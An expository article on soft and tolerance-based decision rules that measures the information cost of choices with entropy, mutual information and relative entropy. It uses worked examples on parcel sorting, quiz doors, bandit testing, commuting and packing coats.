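# Choosing with limited information: soft and tolerance-based decision rules

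## What does a decision cost in information?

Soft and tolerance-based decision rules allow choices other than the single best option. Under a soft rule, better actions are more probable, but worse ones keep some probability. Under a tolerance rule, any action is acceptable if its utility is within a margin ε of the best. Economists, psychologists, biologists and AI researchers all work with such rules, largely because an agent that always takes the best action must tell its options apart however little they differ, and this may require more information than the agent can acquire or process. Determining when this happens requires a way to measure the information in a decision.

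Herbert Simon raised the problem in the 1950s without such a count. Economic theory at the time assumed a chooser who can rank every possible outcome and compute which action leads to the best one. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity, and asked for a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms really have. (A house seller, for instance, might treat every offer above $15,000 as simply satisfactory.)

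Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to study communication, provides a way to measure how much information a decision requires. Daniel Polani, Thomas Martinetz and Jan Kim applied it to agents in 2001, asking how much an agent needs to know about the world to pick its best action. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims modelled people whose actions can depend on their observations only through a channel of limited capacity. Economists call this approach rational inattention and use it to explain, for example, why prices react slowly to news.

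### Counting the bits

A worker in a parcel depot puts each parcel on one of four vans. The parcels are for four districts and arrive equally often for each. The *state* S is the situation the agent faces, here the district on the label. The *action* A is the choice of van. The *utility* U(s,a) measures how good an action is in a state. For example, it could be 1 if the van goes to that district and 0 if it doesn't. (Researchers who study learning call it reward or value.) A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It can be a fixed rule, such as "north parcels go on van 1", or it can be partly random.

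Entropy measures how uncertain one is about something before looking:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

With four equally likely districts, the entropy is 2 bits, and it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out where a parcel is going ("north or east?", then either "north?" or "south?"). If half the parcels went north, a quarter east and an eighth each south and west, the entropy would drop to 1.75 bits, because asking "north?" first would be enough for half the parcels.

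Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable that disappears, on average, once one knows another. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, give it in several equivalent forms, of which the handiest here is

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A|S),$$

where H(A|S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains when the state is known. Applied to states and actions under a policy, this quantity is the *policy complexity*. It measures how strongly the choice depends on the situation.

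If each district has its own van and the worker makes no mistakes, H(A) is 2 bits, H(A|S) is 0, and the policy uses 2 bits per parcel. If one van serves all four districts, the best action is the same everywhere, so the worker doesn't need to read the labels and the policy uses 0 bits. Loading vans at random makes the behavior as unpredictable as possible, but it also uses 0 bits because the choices don't depend on the labels. A worker who picks the right van 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time uses about 0.64 bits, so accepting errors on 30% of the parcels reduces the information used by roughly two thirds.

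Two policies can earn the same utility and still differ in complexity. Suppose there are two equally likely states. Action 1 is best in the first, and both actions are equally good in the second. An agent that breaks the tie with a coin flip uses 0.31 bits, because its choice of action depends on the state. An agent that always takes action 1 earns the same utility and uses no bits. This is why Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006), in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, look for the policy with the least complexity among those that reach a given utility, and that minimum complexity is the *relevant information*.

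The last quantity is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

$$D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here q is a *default distribution*, the action probabilities the agent starts from before it considers the state or deliberates. In the depot with uneven traffic, if each district again has its own van, the default can be how often the worker loads each van overall. A north parcel then requires 1 bit, because the default already gives its van a probability of one half. An east parcel requires 2 bits, and a south or west parcel requires 3. The average over all parcels is 1.75 bits, which equals the policy complexity. In general, when the default equals the agent's overall action frequencies, mutual information is the average relative entropy between the policy in each state and the default.

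### Amount and value

None of these numbers measures what the information is worth. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard proposed measuring that as the utility an agent can get with a piece of information minus what it can get without it. In the depot with four equally busy districts, a worker who can't see the labels gets a quarter of the parcels right, and one who can gets all of them right. Seeing a label provides 2 bits of information however much a correct delivery earns, but it is worth €30 per parcel if a correct delivery earns €40, and only 30 cents if it earns 40 cents.

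Polani and colleagues treat the amount of information and its value as a pair. Howard's measure of value is in the same units as the utility, so it doesn't transfer between problems. Bits are the same in every problem, but they don't reflect the stakes. A quiz contestant who must always open the better of two doors needs one bit whether the prizes differ by a fortune or by one unit.

The theory weighs utility against information using the *information price*, 1/β, which is the utility that one unit of information costs the agent. At €40 a delivery, following the label perfectly adds €30 for 2 bits of information, or €15 per bit. If a bit costs a worker more than that, ignoring labels is better than following them perfectly, but a soft rule, in which the label influences the choice without determining it, can be better than both. Notation varies between papers, and some use β for the price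 itself. Instead of a price, the theory can set a hard limit on how much information the agent can use per decision, called its *capacity*.

### Three costs under one name

"The information cost of a decision" can mean at least three things: what the agent must learn to know which actions are good, what it must take in about the present situation, and the work of getting from a default to a choice. These three quantities can differ widely in the same problem, and papers often don't distinguish them.

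**Learning.** On the first morning the worker knows that each van serves one district, but not which. There are 24 possible arrangements, so learning the right one takes log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits, and the worker only has to do this once. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by representing the unknown environment as a random variable E. Identifying the environment completely takes H(E) bits, but an agent often needs far fewer. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly picks from the same set of slot machines with unknown payoffs, it only has to learn which machine is best, A\*, and that takes at most H(A\*) bits. An agent willing to settle for a good machine needs even fewer bits, given by the mutual information I(E;A) between the environment and the agent's target action A.

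The entropy H(A\*) also appears in a performance guarantee. Thompson sampling is a standard learning method: draw one plausible environment from one's current beliefs, then act as if it were the true one. Over T rounds with |A| machines and mean payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected total shortfall against always playing the best machine is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,|A|\,H(A^*)\,T}$$

The entropy is measured in natural-log units. An agent that is nearly sure at the start which machine is best has little to learn and should lose little. Adding machines raises the bound faster than it raises the entropy, because the bound also depends directly on the number of machines, |A|. An agent that needs only a few bits can still take a long time to get them.

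Information can be expensive to obtain even when a decision needs only a few bits. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, repeat Sims's example of a prospector who can find out whether there is oil underground only by drilling a test well. If oil is as likely as not, the well yields 1 bit, but the cost that matters is the cost of drilling. Polani and colleagues leave such acquisition costs out of their framework.

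**Using the state.** A fully trained worker still has to look at every label. Policy complexity, I(S;A), measures the information this takes, and the worker needs it again for each decision as long as the policy stays the same. The label is in plain view, but the worker has limited attention for reading it and acting on it. Maćkowiak and colleagues make the same point about a manager who sets prices. The market data may all be online, but a price that follows every movement in the market takes more attention than a fixed one. Arumugam and colleagues limit what an agent acquires from its environment, which they note is a fundamentally different notion of capacity from the limit on I(S;A) in earlier work on compressing policies.

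Learning the state isn't always clearly separate from using it. For example, a coin toss each morning might decide which of two vans serves which of two districts. The right van then depends on both the parcel's label and the toss. Knowing only one gives no information about where the parcel should go, but knowing both determines it, and the mutual information between the action and the pair is 1 bit. We can't tell from that figure whether the worker had to learn the label, the toss, or only how the two relate. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) raises this objection to the standard formula and replaces the formula with separate terms for the options' characteristics and for the state. The objection seems right for cases like this one, where the options are unfamiliar. When the agent already knows what each option is, the separate terms reduce to the standard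 cost.

**Deliberating.** Chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules, so they have to compute the information they lack rather than observe it. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and found that a selective search could manage with fewer than 100.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, model deliberation as a search that turns default choice probabilities into final ones, and they penalize it by relative entropy. They require a measure that varies continuously with the probability that a random draw from the default hits the target, is larger for less probable targets, and adds up when the agent narrows the options in stages. Only the negative logarithm of that probability meets these requirements, up to a constant factor. If one option in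 eight is acceptable and the agent draws at random, it needs eight draws on average, and the measure is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (2018) treats the simplest case, with only one possible state. Policy complexity is then necessarily zero, but the agent still starts from a prior strategy and uses resources to search for something better. *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2019), an experiment on sorting ellipses by roundness, uses the same quantity as a capacity that limits how many bits the policy may depart from the prior strategy.

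Ortega and colleagues argue that subtracting a penalty for thinking from utility just produces another utility function. Maximizing that function exactly also takes thought, which would need its own penalty, and so on without end. They instead picture an agent that tries to maximize plain utility and runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee. To an outside observer, the result looks like a deliberate trade-off between utility and effort, but the agent never has to calculate one.

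The depot example shows the three costs separately. The default in the table is uniform, so the worker is equally likely to reach for any van before thinking about the choice.

| Cost | Measure | Each district has its own van | One van serves every district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what is best | Entropy of the unknown best rule | 4.58 bits, once | 2 bits, once |
| Using the state | I(S;A) | 2 bits per parcel | 0 bits |
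| Deliberating | Average relative entropy from the default | 2 bits per parcel | 2 bits per parcel |

In the right-hand column, the worker needs no information from the label but still has to overcome the default habit of reaching anywhere. In general, the average deliberation cost equals the policy complexity plus the relative entropy between the agent's overall action frequencies and its default. The relative entropy falls to zero once the default matches those frequencies, which is one way to describe forming a habit.

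Some models deliberately merge deliberation cost with policy complexity. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026; this Sims is a cognitive scientist, not the economist) gives a learning agent a default that tracks its own recent actions, so that the average deliberation cost approximates the policy complexity. It then models thinking time in each state as a fixed delay plus a constant times that state's deliberation cost, measured as relative entropy. In the paper's simulated grid worlds, the agent is slow near holes and cliff edges and fast elsewhere. This pattern is a prediction about latency, because the simulations include no measured human reaction times.

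It also rests on an assumption about how the number of bits affects decision time. For Wu and Sims, each extra bit adds the same delay, but in the random search of Ortega and colleagues, each extra bit doubles the expected number of draws. In that search, 3 bits take 8 draws and 10 bits take about 1,000. The two accounts could be compatible if the agent checks many options in parallel, which the search method allows. If the agent has to check them one at a time, even a modest number of bits can mean a very long wait.

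## Why can picking the best option take more information than it is worth?

If the larger prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, a quiz contestant who must always open the better door needs 1 bit of information, however much the prizes differ. Polani and colleagues compare two versions of this game. In the first, one door pays 100,000 units and the other pays nothing. In the second, the worse door pays 99,999, so most people would hardly care which door they got.

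The gap, Δ, is the difference between the prizes. A contestant who ignores the clues and always opens the left door gets the smaller prize half the time, and so loses Δ/2 on average. This loss shrinks as the gap shrinks, but the amount of information needed to pick the larger prize does not.

| Gap between the prizes | Bits needed to open the best door every time | Average loss from always opening the left door |
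|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The requirement jumps from 0 to 1 bit as soon as the gap is above zero. Buying the whole bit beats ignoring the clues only if it costs less than Δ/2, so at an information price of 10 units per bit, the contestant should find out where the 100,000 is but shouldn't bother when the gap is a single unit. (A soft rule removes the jump, because the information it uses falls smoothly to zero with the gap.)

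A limit on capacity makes the problem worse. Suppose the contestant plays both games but has time to find out the answer in only one. Picking the best door in both takes 2 bits, and a rule that distinguishes only "best" from "not best" gives no reason to use the one available bit on the game with 100,000 at stake rather than the game with a single unit at stake. Polani and colleagues expect such trade-offs to matter in biology, since organisms often operate close to the limits of their information processing.

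The mismatch also grows with the number of doors. If one of 1,024 doors is worth 100,000 and the rest are worth 99,999, finding the best one takes 10 bits and gains less than one unit over a random pick. In general, if K options are equally likely to be the best, identifying the best one takes log K bits. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) notes that this number grows without limit as K increases.

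### Ties and near-ties

Exact ties can waste information too. In the 2001 version of their theory, Polani, Martinetz and Kim had the agent choose evenly among all the best actions in each state. The coin-flipping agent in the earlier example followed this rule, so it used 0.31 bits that it didn't need. It always takes action 1 in state 1, where only that action is best, and takes it half the time in state 2, where the two actions tie. H(A) is therefore 0.81 bits and H(A|S) is 0.5 bits, a difference of 0.31 bits.

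The 2006 paper removes this waste with a minimization:

$$I(S;A^*) = \min_{\pi}\, I(S;A) \quad \text{such that } \pi(a|s)>0 \text{ only if } a \text{ is optimal in } s$$

Among the policies that use only best actions, this selects one whose choices depend least on the state. It can't reduce expected utility, because these are exactly the policies that maximize it.

But the minimization helps only when the tie is exact. If action 1 becomes a millionth of a unit worse than action 2 in state 2, each state has its own best action and the minimum rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though always taking action 1 would lose only half a millionth of a unit on average. The minimization also doesn't help the quiz contestant, who has only one best door in each state, however small the gap.

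Polani and colleagues therefore replace the maximum utility in the constraint with a lower target. If the doors pay 100,000 and 99,999, a contestant with a target of 99,999.5 needs no information. If they pay 100,000 and nothing, reaching the same target requires nearly the full bit.

### Noisy payoffs

So far the contestant could settle the question with one good clue. Suppose instead that each door pays a random amount around a fixed average, like a slot machine, and the contestant must try both to find the better one. The answer still contains at most 1 bit, but each draw now reveals only a small part of it. If the payoffs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and their averages differ by Δ, the relative entropy between the two distributions is Δ²/2σ² (in natural-log units). Halving the gap therefore cuts the information from each draw to about a quarter, so the contestant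 needs about four times as many draws.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, worked out the exact cost for two such options with equal, known variances. If the agent may be wrong with probability at most δ, and δ is small, the best possible strategy takes on average about

$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

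draws in total. With σ = 1 and a 1% chance of error, that is about 37 draws for a gap of 1, 3,700 for a gap of 0.1 and 370,000 for a gap of 0.01. An agent that knows both averages beforehand, and only has to work out which door has which, can manage with a quarter of these numbers. The inverse square remains.

This problem is harsher than the original quiz, where the answer became less valuable but still took only 1 bit. Here the number of draws needed grows without limit as the gap between the averages shrinks. Each halving of the gap quadruples that number and halves what the agent gains from every later correct choice. If the averages are exactly equal, no door is better, and an agent that refuses to stop without a winner may go on drawing forever.

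With many options, the closest rivals can account for most of the information needed to find the best one. Let W be the sum of 1/Δ² over all the options except the best, where Δ is an option's gap from the best. Suppose 16 options trail the best by 1/2, four by 1/4 and one by 1/8. Each group adds 64 to W, so ruling out the single closest rival takes as much information as ruling out the 16 most distant options together.

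In 2016 Lijie Chen and Jian Li conjectured that the lowest achievable number of draws is W(ln(1/δ) + Ent), up to a constant factor. The rivals are sorted into groups whose gaps lie within a factor of two of each other, and Ent is the entropy of how the work is spread over these groups. In September 2026, Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (*A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*) and Yao, Zhao and Zhou (*Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*) proved the conjecture for normally distributed payoffs with σ = 1. Yao and colleagues also checked their main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

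The entropy appears because an agent must divide its permitted risk of error among the groups. Aronow and colleagues explain that the division that requires the least information gives each group risk in proportion to its share of W, which leads to the formula above. In the example with 21 rivals, the three groups contribute equally, so Ent is ln 3, or about 1.1. With a 1% chance of error, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and the spread over different gap sizes makes the formula's total nearly a quarter larger.

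Those figures apply to the best strategy for a particular set of gaps. If the gaps are unknown, a single strategy that has to work for any of them may need additional draws, on the order of (1/g²) ln ln(1/g) when the smallest gap g is small. Yao and colleagues trace these additional draws to a 1964 result by Farrell for two options. The double logarithm grows so slowly that it matters far less than the 1/g² factor.

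### When finding the winner doesn't pay

Whether an agent should look for the better option depends on how often it will use the answer. Suppose it makes T choices, including those made while testing. Picking an option at random and staying with it loses TΔ/2 on average, where Δ is the gap between the options. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, study this problem with σ = 1 and note that an agent that knows the gap can pick at random when TΔ² is at most 1. With a gap of 0.01 and 10,000 choices, a random pick loses 50 units on average. This loss would be hard to notice because the total payoff varies by chance with a standard deviation of 100 units. Finding the better option with 99% confidence would take 370,000 draws, which is 37 times the agent's total number of choices.

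Companies face the same problem when they test two versions of a web page on some visitors and show the winner to everyone else. The usual method makes the test large enough to reliably detect a given difference. In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) instead choose the size that maximizes expected profit over all visitors, including those who see the worse page during the test. They used 2,101 earlier website tests to estimate how much pages typically differ, then applied the estimate to a site expecting 100,000 visitors, with clicks standing in for profit.

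| Plan | Visitors per page in the test | Chance of choosing the worse page | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0 | 50% | 68,000 |
| Conventional test | 18,468 | 3.6% | 69,060 |
| Profit-maximizing test | 2,284 | 10.0% | 69,536 |
| Know the better page from the start | 0 | 0% | 69,693 |

The profit-maximizing test picks the worse page almost three times as often as the conventional test but gets 476 more clicks. Its mistakes happen mostly when the two pages are nearly equal, so each one loses few clicks. To avoid such mistakes, the conventional test shows the worse page to 18,468 people. These figures are expected values from a fitted model, not field trial results, and they assume that new pages will differ about as much as past ones did. If they do, the case against the larger, conventional test is strong.

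In another of their examples, an advertiser has a million potential customers but would need about 4.8 million people in each group to detect a small difference in sales by the conventional method. With 11,391 people per group, the advertiser would make the wrong choice only 6.9% of the time.

Having to declare a winner also lowers the expected result. On the website, Thompson sampling, which keeps adjusting how often it shows each page, would get an expected 69,672 clicks, only 21 fewer than if the best page were known from the start. Garivier and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, the best strategy that tests and then commits loses about twice as much as the best strategy that never has to commit. Feit and Berman still consider a single small test reasonable where continuous adjustment is expensive to set up.

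### The information in a whole policy

An agent that moves through an unfamiliar world has to learn the best action for every state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an optimal policy reveals about such a world. Their model world has n states and m actions, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed but unknown probabilities. The agent sees the current state and always takes the same action in a given state. Before anyone learns the policy, all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely.

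There are mⁿ such policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that almost every world has exactly one optimal policy, because an exact tie would require the probabilities to line up perfectly. They also prove that each policy is optimal in an equally large share of the possible worlds. If two actions swap effects in some state, the new best policy is the old one with those two actions swapped, so no policy has an advantage over the others. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in mⁿ and gives exactly

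$$\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m$$

bits about the world. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits.

The agent has to learn this information only once if the world stays the same. Using the finished policy then takes at most log₂ m bits per decision, or 2 bits in the example. The total is far less than a complete description of the world, since exact transition probabilities would take infinitely many bits. An agent can therefore act optimally with a very incomplete model. The optimal policy reveals exactly n log₂ m bits if the agent starts with no reason to favor any action over another, and at most that much on average with other starting beliefs.

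The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, however small the differences, so it has the same weakness as strict optimality in the quiz show. If one state pays 0.500001 per step and all the others pay 0.5, the optimal policy still carries the full n log₂ m bits, but no policy does worse than the best by more than a millionth of a unit per step. An agent that accepts a loss of that size can follow any policy and needs no information about the world.

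Harwood and colleagues do not establish how much information a policy between these extremes must carry to come within a given margin of the best. An answer would show how quickly the requirement in the example falls from 20 bits as the permitted loss grows.

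## How does a soft choice rule weigh utility against information?

A commuter can drive to work by the main road, a side road or the motorway, and habitually takes the main road on 80% of mornings and each of the other two on 10%. This morning roadworks have slowed the main road, so the side road saves 10 minutes and the motorway saves 20. Working this out takes thought. Suppose this commuter finds processing one unit of information as burdensome as 10 minutes of driving. It isn't obvious whether the commuter should stick to habit, always take the fastest road, or do something in between.

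The theory scores each policy by its expected utility minus the cost of departing from the default distribution q:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a)\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

Natural logarithms keep the algebra simple and give information in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The weight on information, 1/β, is therefore in units of utility per nat, and a weight of 100 per nat is about 69 per bit. For the commuter, the weight is 10 minutes per nat, so β is 0.1.

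Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, finds the best policy with standard calculus:

1. Raising the probability of action a slightly changes J at the rate U(a) − (1/β)(ln[π(a)/q(a)] + 1).
2. The probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability that one action gains must come from another. At the maximum no such transfer helps, which means that the rate in step 1 is the same number, ν, for every action.
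3. Setting the rate equal to ν and solving for π(a) gives q(a)e^{βU(a)} times a factor that is the same for all actions.
4. Choosing that factor so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives the soft rule:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{q(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a q(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$$

Only one policy achieves the maximum, because the relative entropy of a mixture of two different policies is always less than the average of their separate relative entropies. Physicists call this policy a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. With a uniform default, it becomes the "softmax" rule of machine learning.

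| Road | Minutes saved | Habit | Weight, q(a)e^{βU(a)} | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0 | 80% | 0.80 | 44% |
| Side road | 10 | 10% | 0.27 | 15% |
| Motorway | 20 | 10% | 0.74 | 41% |

The soft rule saves 9.7 minutes on average, and subtracting a 3.7-minute penalty for thought leaves about 6. Habit alone saves 3 minutes with no penalty. Always taking the motorway saves 20 minutes but uses ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of information. The penalty for that is 23 minutes, so the commuter would do better to rely on habit.

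Utilities affect the choice only through their differences. If information has a weight of 10 minutes per nat, a 20-minute advantage for the motorway multiplies its odds against the main road by e², or about 7.4, whatever the initial odds. Doubling all the utilities has the same effect as halving the weight.

The commuter can choose with the same probabilities by sampling, without calculating the exponentials in advance or comparing the roads. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, describe a procedure in which the agent draws an action from its default, accepts it with probability e^{β(U(a) − T)}, where T is the highest utility available, and draws again if it rejects it. The commuter would accept the motorway whenever it was drawn, the side road 37% of the time and the main road 14% of the time, and would need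 about four draws on average. The procedure requires knowing how good the best road is, but not which road it is. Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar search over a million options and found that average utility rose with search effort, but by less and less. The amount of search depended on the mix of good and bad options, not on how many there were.

### From habit to strict optimality

The agent keeps to its default as β approaches zero, because the penalty on information becomes prohibitive. As β grows without limit, the penalty vanishes and the agent always takes the best action. If several actions tie for best, it divides its choices among them in proportion to their default probabilities. The highest achievable score is (1/β) ln Z, which *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) treats as the value of the whole choice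 to an agent with limited resources. For the commuter, this value rises with β from 3 minutes, the average saving under habit, to 20 minutes, the saving on the best road.

A hard limit on capacity leads to the same rule. Bhandari shows that maximizing utility under a cap on relative entropy is equivalent to maximizing utility minus a penalty per nat, with the penalty set so that the soft rule uses exactly the permitted amount. Matějka and McKay (2015) point out in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that a cap and a fixed penalty have different effects when the problem changes. If the stakes rise, an agent with a fixed penalty processes more information, but an agent at a binding cap can't, so its implicit penalty rises instead.

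### The two doors, solved

The quiz contestant who is equally likely to find the larger prize behind either door has a default of one half for each. With a gap Δ between the prizes, the soft rule gives

$$\pi(\text{better door})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

The information it uses is 1 bit minus the entropy of that choice. At a price of 100 units per nat, this comes to:

| Gap between the prizes | Chance of opening the better door | Bits used |
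|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 73.1% | 0.16 |
| 300 | 95.3% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 1 |

Strict optimality requires the whole bit in every row. Under the soft rule, the information used for small gaps is about

$$\frac{(\beta\Delta)^2}{8\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

The square appears because a small gap raises the chance of opening the better door βΔ/4 above one half, and the information in a slight preference grows with the square of that preference. Halving a small gap therefore cuts the information to a quarter. When the gap is small, the penalty for information cancels about half of the contestant's gain in utility.

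At a gap of 100, the soft rule earns 23 units more than a random pick, minus 11 for the information it uses, for a net gain of 12. Using the full bit of information would earn 50 units more than a random pick, minus 69, for a net loss of 19. A contestant who could only choose between full information and none would therefore do better with none, even though partial information gives a net gain.

The rule also determines how the contestant should divide 1 bit between two games, one with a gap of 100,000 and the other with a gap of 1. Both games must use the same exchange rate between utility and information, and the information used adds up to 1 bit when that rate is about 4,500 units of utility per nat. The contestant then uses all but about nine billionths of a bit on the larger game.

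### When the default is the agent's own average

So far the default has been fixed. An agent that meets many different states can also adjust its habits to them, and since a mismatch between the default and the agent's overall action frequencies only adds to the average cost, the best default is those frequencies themselves. (A lemma in *The information bottleneck method*, a paper on compressing data while keeping what is relevant, proves this.) The average relative entropy is then the policy complexity, and the objective becomes

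$$\max_{\pi}\; E[U(S,A)]-\frac{1}{\beta}I(S;A)$$

The solution has the same form as before, with the average behavior p(a) as the default:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{Z(s)},\qquad p(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,\pi(a|s)$$

These equations are circular, because the policy depends on the average and the average depends on the policy. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972, solves them iteratively. It starts from any default that gives every action some probability, computes the best policy for that default, replaces the default with the policy's average, and repeats. Neither step can lower the objective, because the first finds the best policy for the current default and the second finds the best default for that policy. Genewein and colleagues note that the algorithm is guaranteed to converge to the maximum, and Polani and colleagues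 use it to calculate relevant information.

Suppose a traveler packs one coat for a day that is equally likely to be cold or warm. A heavy coat is worth 10 on a cold day and nothing on a warm one, a light coat is the reverse, and a medium coat is worth 6 on either. Each nat of information used in choosing subtracts 5 from the payoff, and the starting default is to pick each coat with probability one third.

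On a cold day, the weights are 2.46 for the heavy coat, 0.33 for the light one and 1.11 for the medium one, which makes the probabilities 63%, 9% and 28%. On a warm day, the figures for the heavy and light coats swap. Averaging the two days gives a new default of 36%, 36% and 28%, which the next round starts from. The medium coat's share falls to about 5% after 10 rounds and 0.5% after 20, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue.

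The traveler packs the right coat 88% of the time and the wrong extreme 12% of the time. This gives an average utility of 8.8 units, or 7.2 after subtracting the penalty for information. After the same kind of subtraction, always packing the right coat would leave 6.5 and always packing the medium coat would leave 6. The best policy at this penalty level never uses the medium coat, even though it has the highest average utility of the three coats.

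If the price rises above about 12.2 per nat, the traveler instead packs the medium coat every day without looking at the forecast. With a learned default, an agent facing very expensive information takes whatever single action is best on average, rather than following an arbitrary habit. The contestant at the two doors uses some information at any finite price, because neither door is a better bet beforehand and even the faintest clue is worth a little more than it costs.

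### What each further bit earns

For every amount of information there is a highest expected utility that any policy can reach with it. Plotting one against the other gives the utility-information curve. For two doors with a gap of 100, it runs as follows:

| Bits used | Chance of opening the better door | Units earned by the latest quarter of a bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 0.25 | 78.5% | 28.5 |
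| 0.50 | 89.0% | 10.4 |
| 0.75 | 95.8% | 6.8 |
| 1 | 100% | 4.2 |

The first quarter of the bit adds more utility than the remaining three quarters combined. The same curve appears in data compression, where the task is to store a series of fair coin flips in fewer bits than there are flips by allowing some errors. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026), a tutorial on that problem, traces the curve by running the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm repeatedly, each time with a different weight on bits relative to errors.

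The best policy lies at the point on the curve where the slope, measured in utility per nat, is 1/β. If one more nat added more utility than the 1/β subtracted for using it, the agent should use more information, and if it added less, the agent should use less. A small β puts the agent on the steep part of the curve at the left, and as β increases the agent moves right, to where the curve is flatter.

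The curve of maximum utility against information never gets steeper as information increases. An agent could follow a policy that uses little information on some occasions and one that uses more on others, which would achieve the average of their utilities using no more than the average of their information. If the curve got steeper anywhere, it would lie below what this mixture achieves.

In the two-door example, an agent that is right with probability r gains utility at a rate of Δ/ln(r/(1 − r)) units per additional nat. When the gap Δ is 100, the rate is 100 units per nat at 73% accuracy, 22 at 99% and 11 at 99.99%. The rate keeps falling as accuracy rises because the remaining errors are rarer, and removing them requires the agent to be almost certain nearly every time. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 300 times as much information as going from 50% to 50.9%, for the same gain in utility.

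At the optimum itself the slope is zero, as long as reaching the optimum takes any information at all. A soft rule with a finite β therefore always stops a little short of it, since an action that is right in one state keeps some probability in every other state. (There are bounds on how much utility this can lose.)

Some curves also have straight stretches. In the coat problem, the curve runs straight from 6 units with no information to 6.9 units at 0.11 bits. The slope of this stretch equals the critical weight on information, 12.2 units per nat. As the weight crosses that value, the traveler's best policy jumps from one end of the stretch to the other. A small change in the weight can therefore change behavior a lot, even though the objective changes smoothly.

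Genewein and colleagues suggest using the curve as a benchmark for real systems. No system can be above it, and one below it could get more utility from the same information or the same utility from less. The comparison requires knowing the utilities and the distribution of states, which are much easier to determine for a designed system than for an animal.

### Other routes to the same formula

The derivation above assumes that relative entropy is the right penalty. Ortega and Braun argue for this choice from nearly the same axioms that Ortega and colleagues later applied to deliberation, including the requirement that penalties add up over successive stages.

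Ortega and Braun illustrate the logarithmic penalty with a single gas molecule in a box. The molecule can start anywhere, and a piston pushes it into a fraction p of the volume. At constant temperature T, this takes kT ln(1/p) of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Setting a coin, a door or a train to a particular position fixes the same number of bits if the starting probabilities are the same, but the work per bit differs. On this view, a decision is a physical change from a default state to a final one, and J corresponds to free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work.

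The physics makes the logarithm plausible but doesn't determine the conversion rate between information and utility, which depends on the device. The result also relies heavily on the axiom that the resources used at each stage add up. A brain or a computer that could reuse work from one stage in the next, or that needed a fixed amount of resources to start thinking, would not satisfy it. Bhandari takes the connection to physics to be only mathematical, so the agent has no literal temperature.

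A year earlier, Ortega and Braun (2011) had put the axioms on utility instead, in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*. If differences in utility depend only on choice probabilities, add up, and are larger for more probable choices, those differences must be proportional to the logarithm of the probabilities. This fixes the form of a soft rule, but it can't explain why an agent should use one, because the axioms already link degrees of preference to probabilities.

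The formula also arises without any limits on information processing. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) describe someone who throws a large number of dice and reports only that the average was 2. Many combinations of throws have this average, and in nearly all of them the frequencies fall off exponentially, from about 48% ones and 25% twos down to 2% sixes. If utility replaces the number on the die, the same counting gives the softmax rule as the most typical behavior for a given average utility. A softmax fit to an animal's or a person's choices is therefore weak evidence that limits on information processing produced them.

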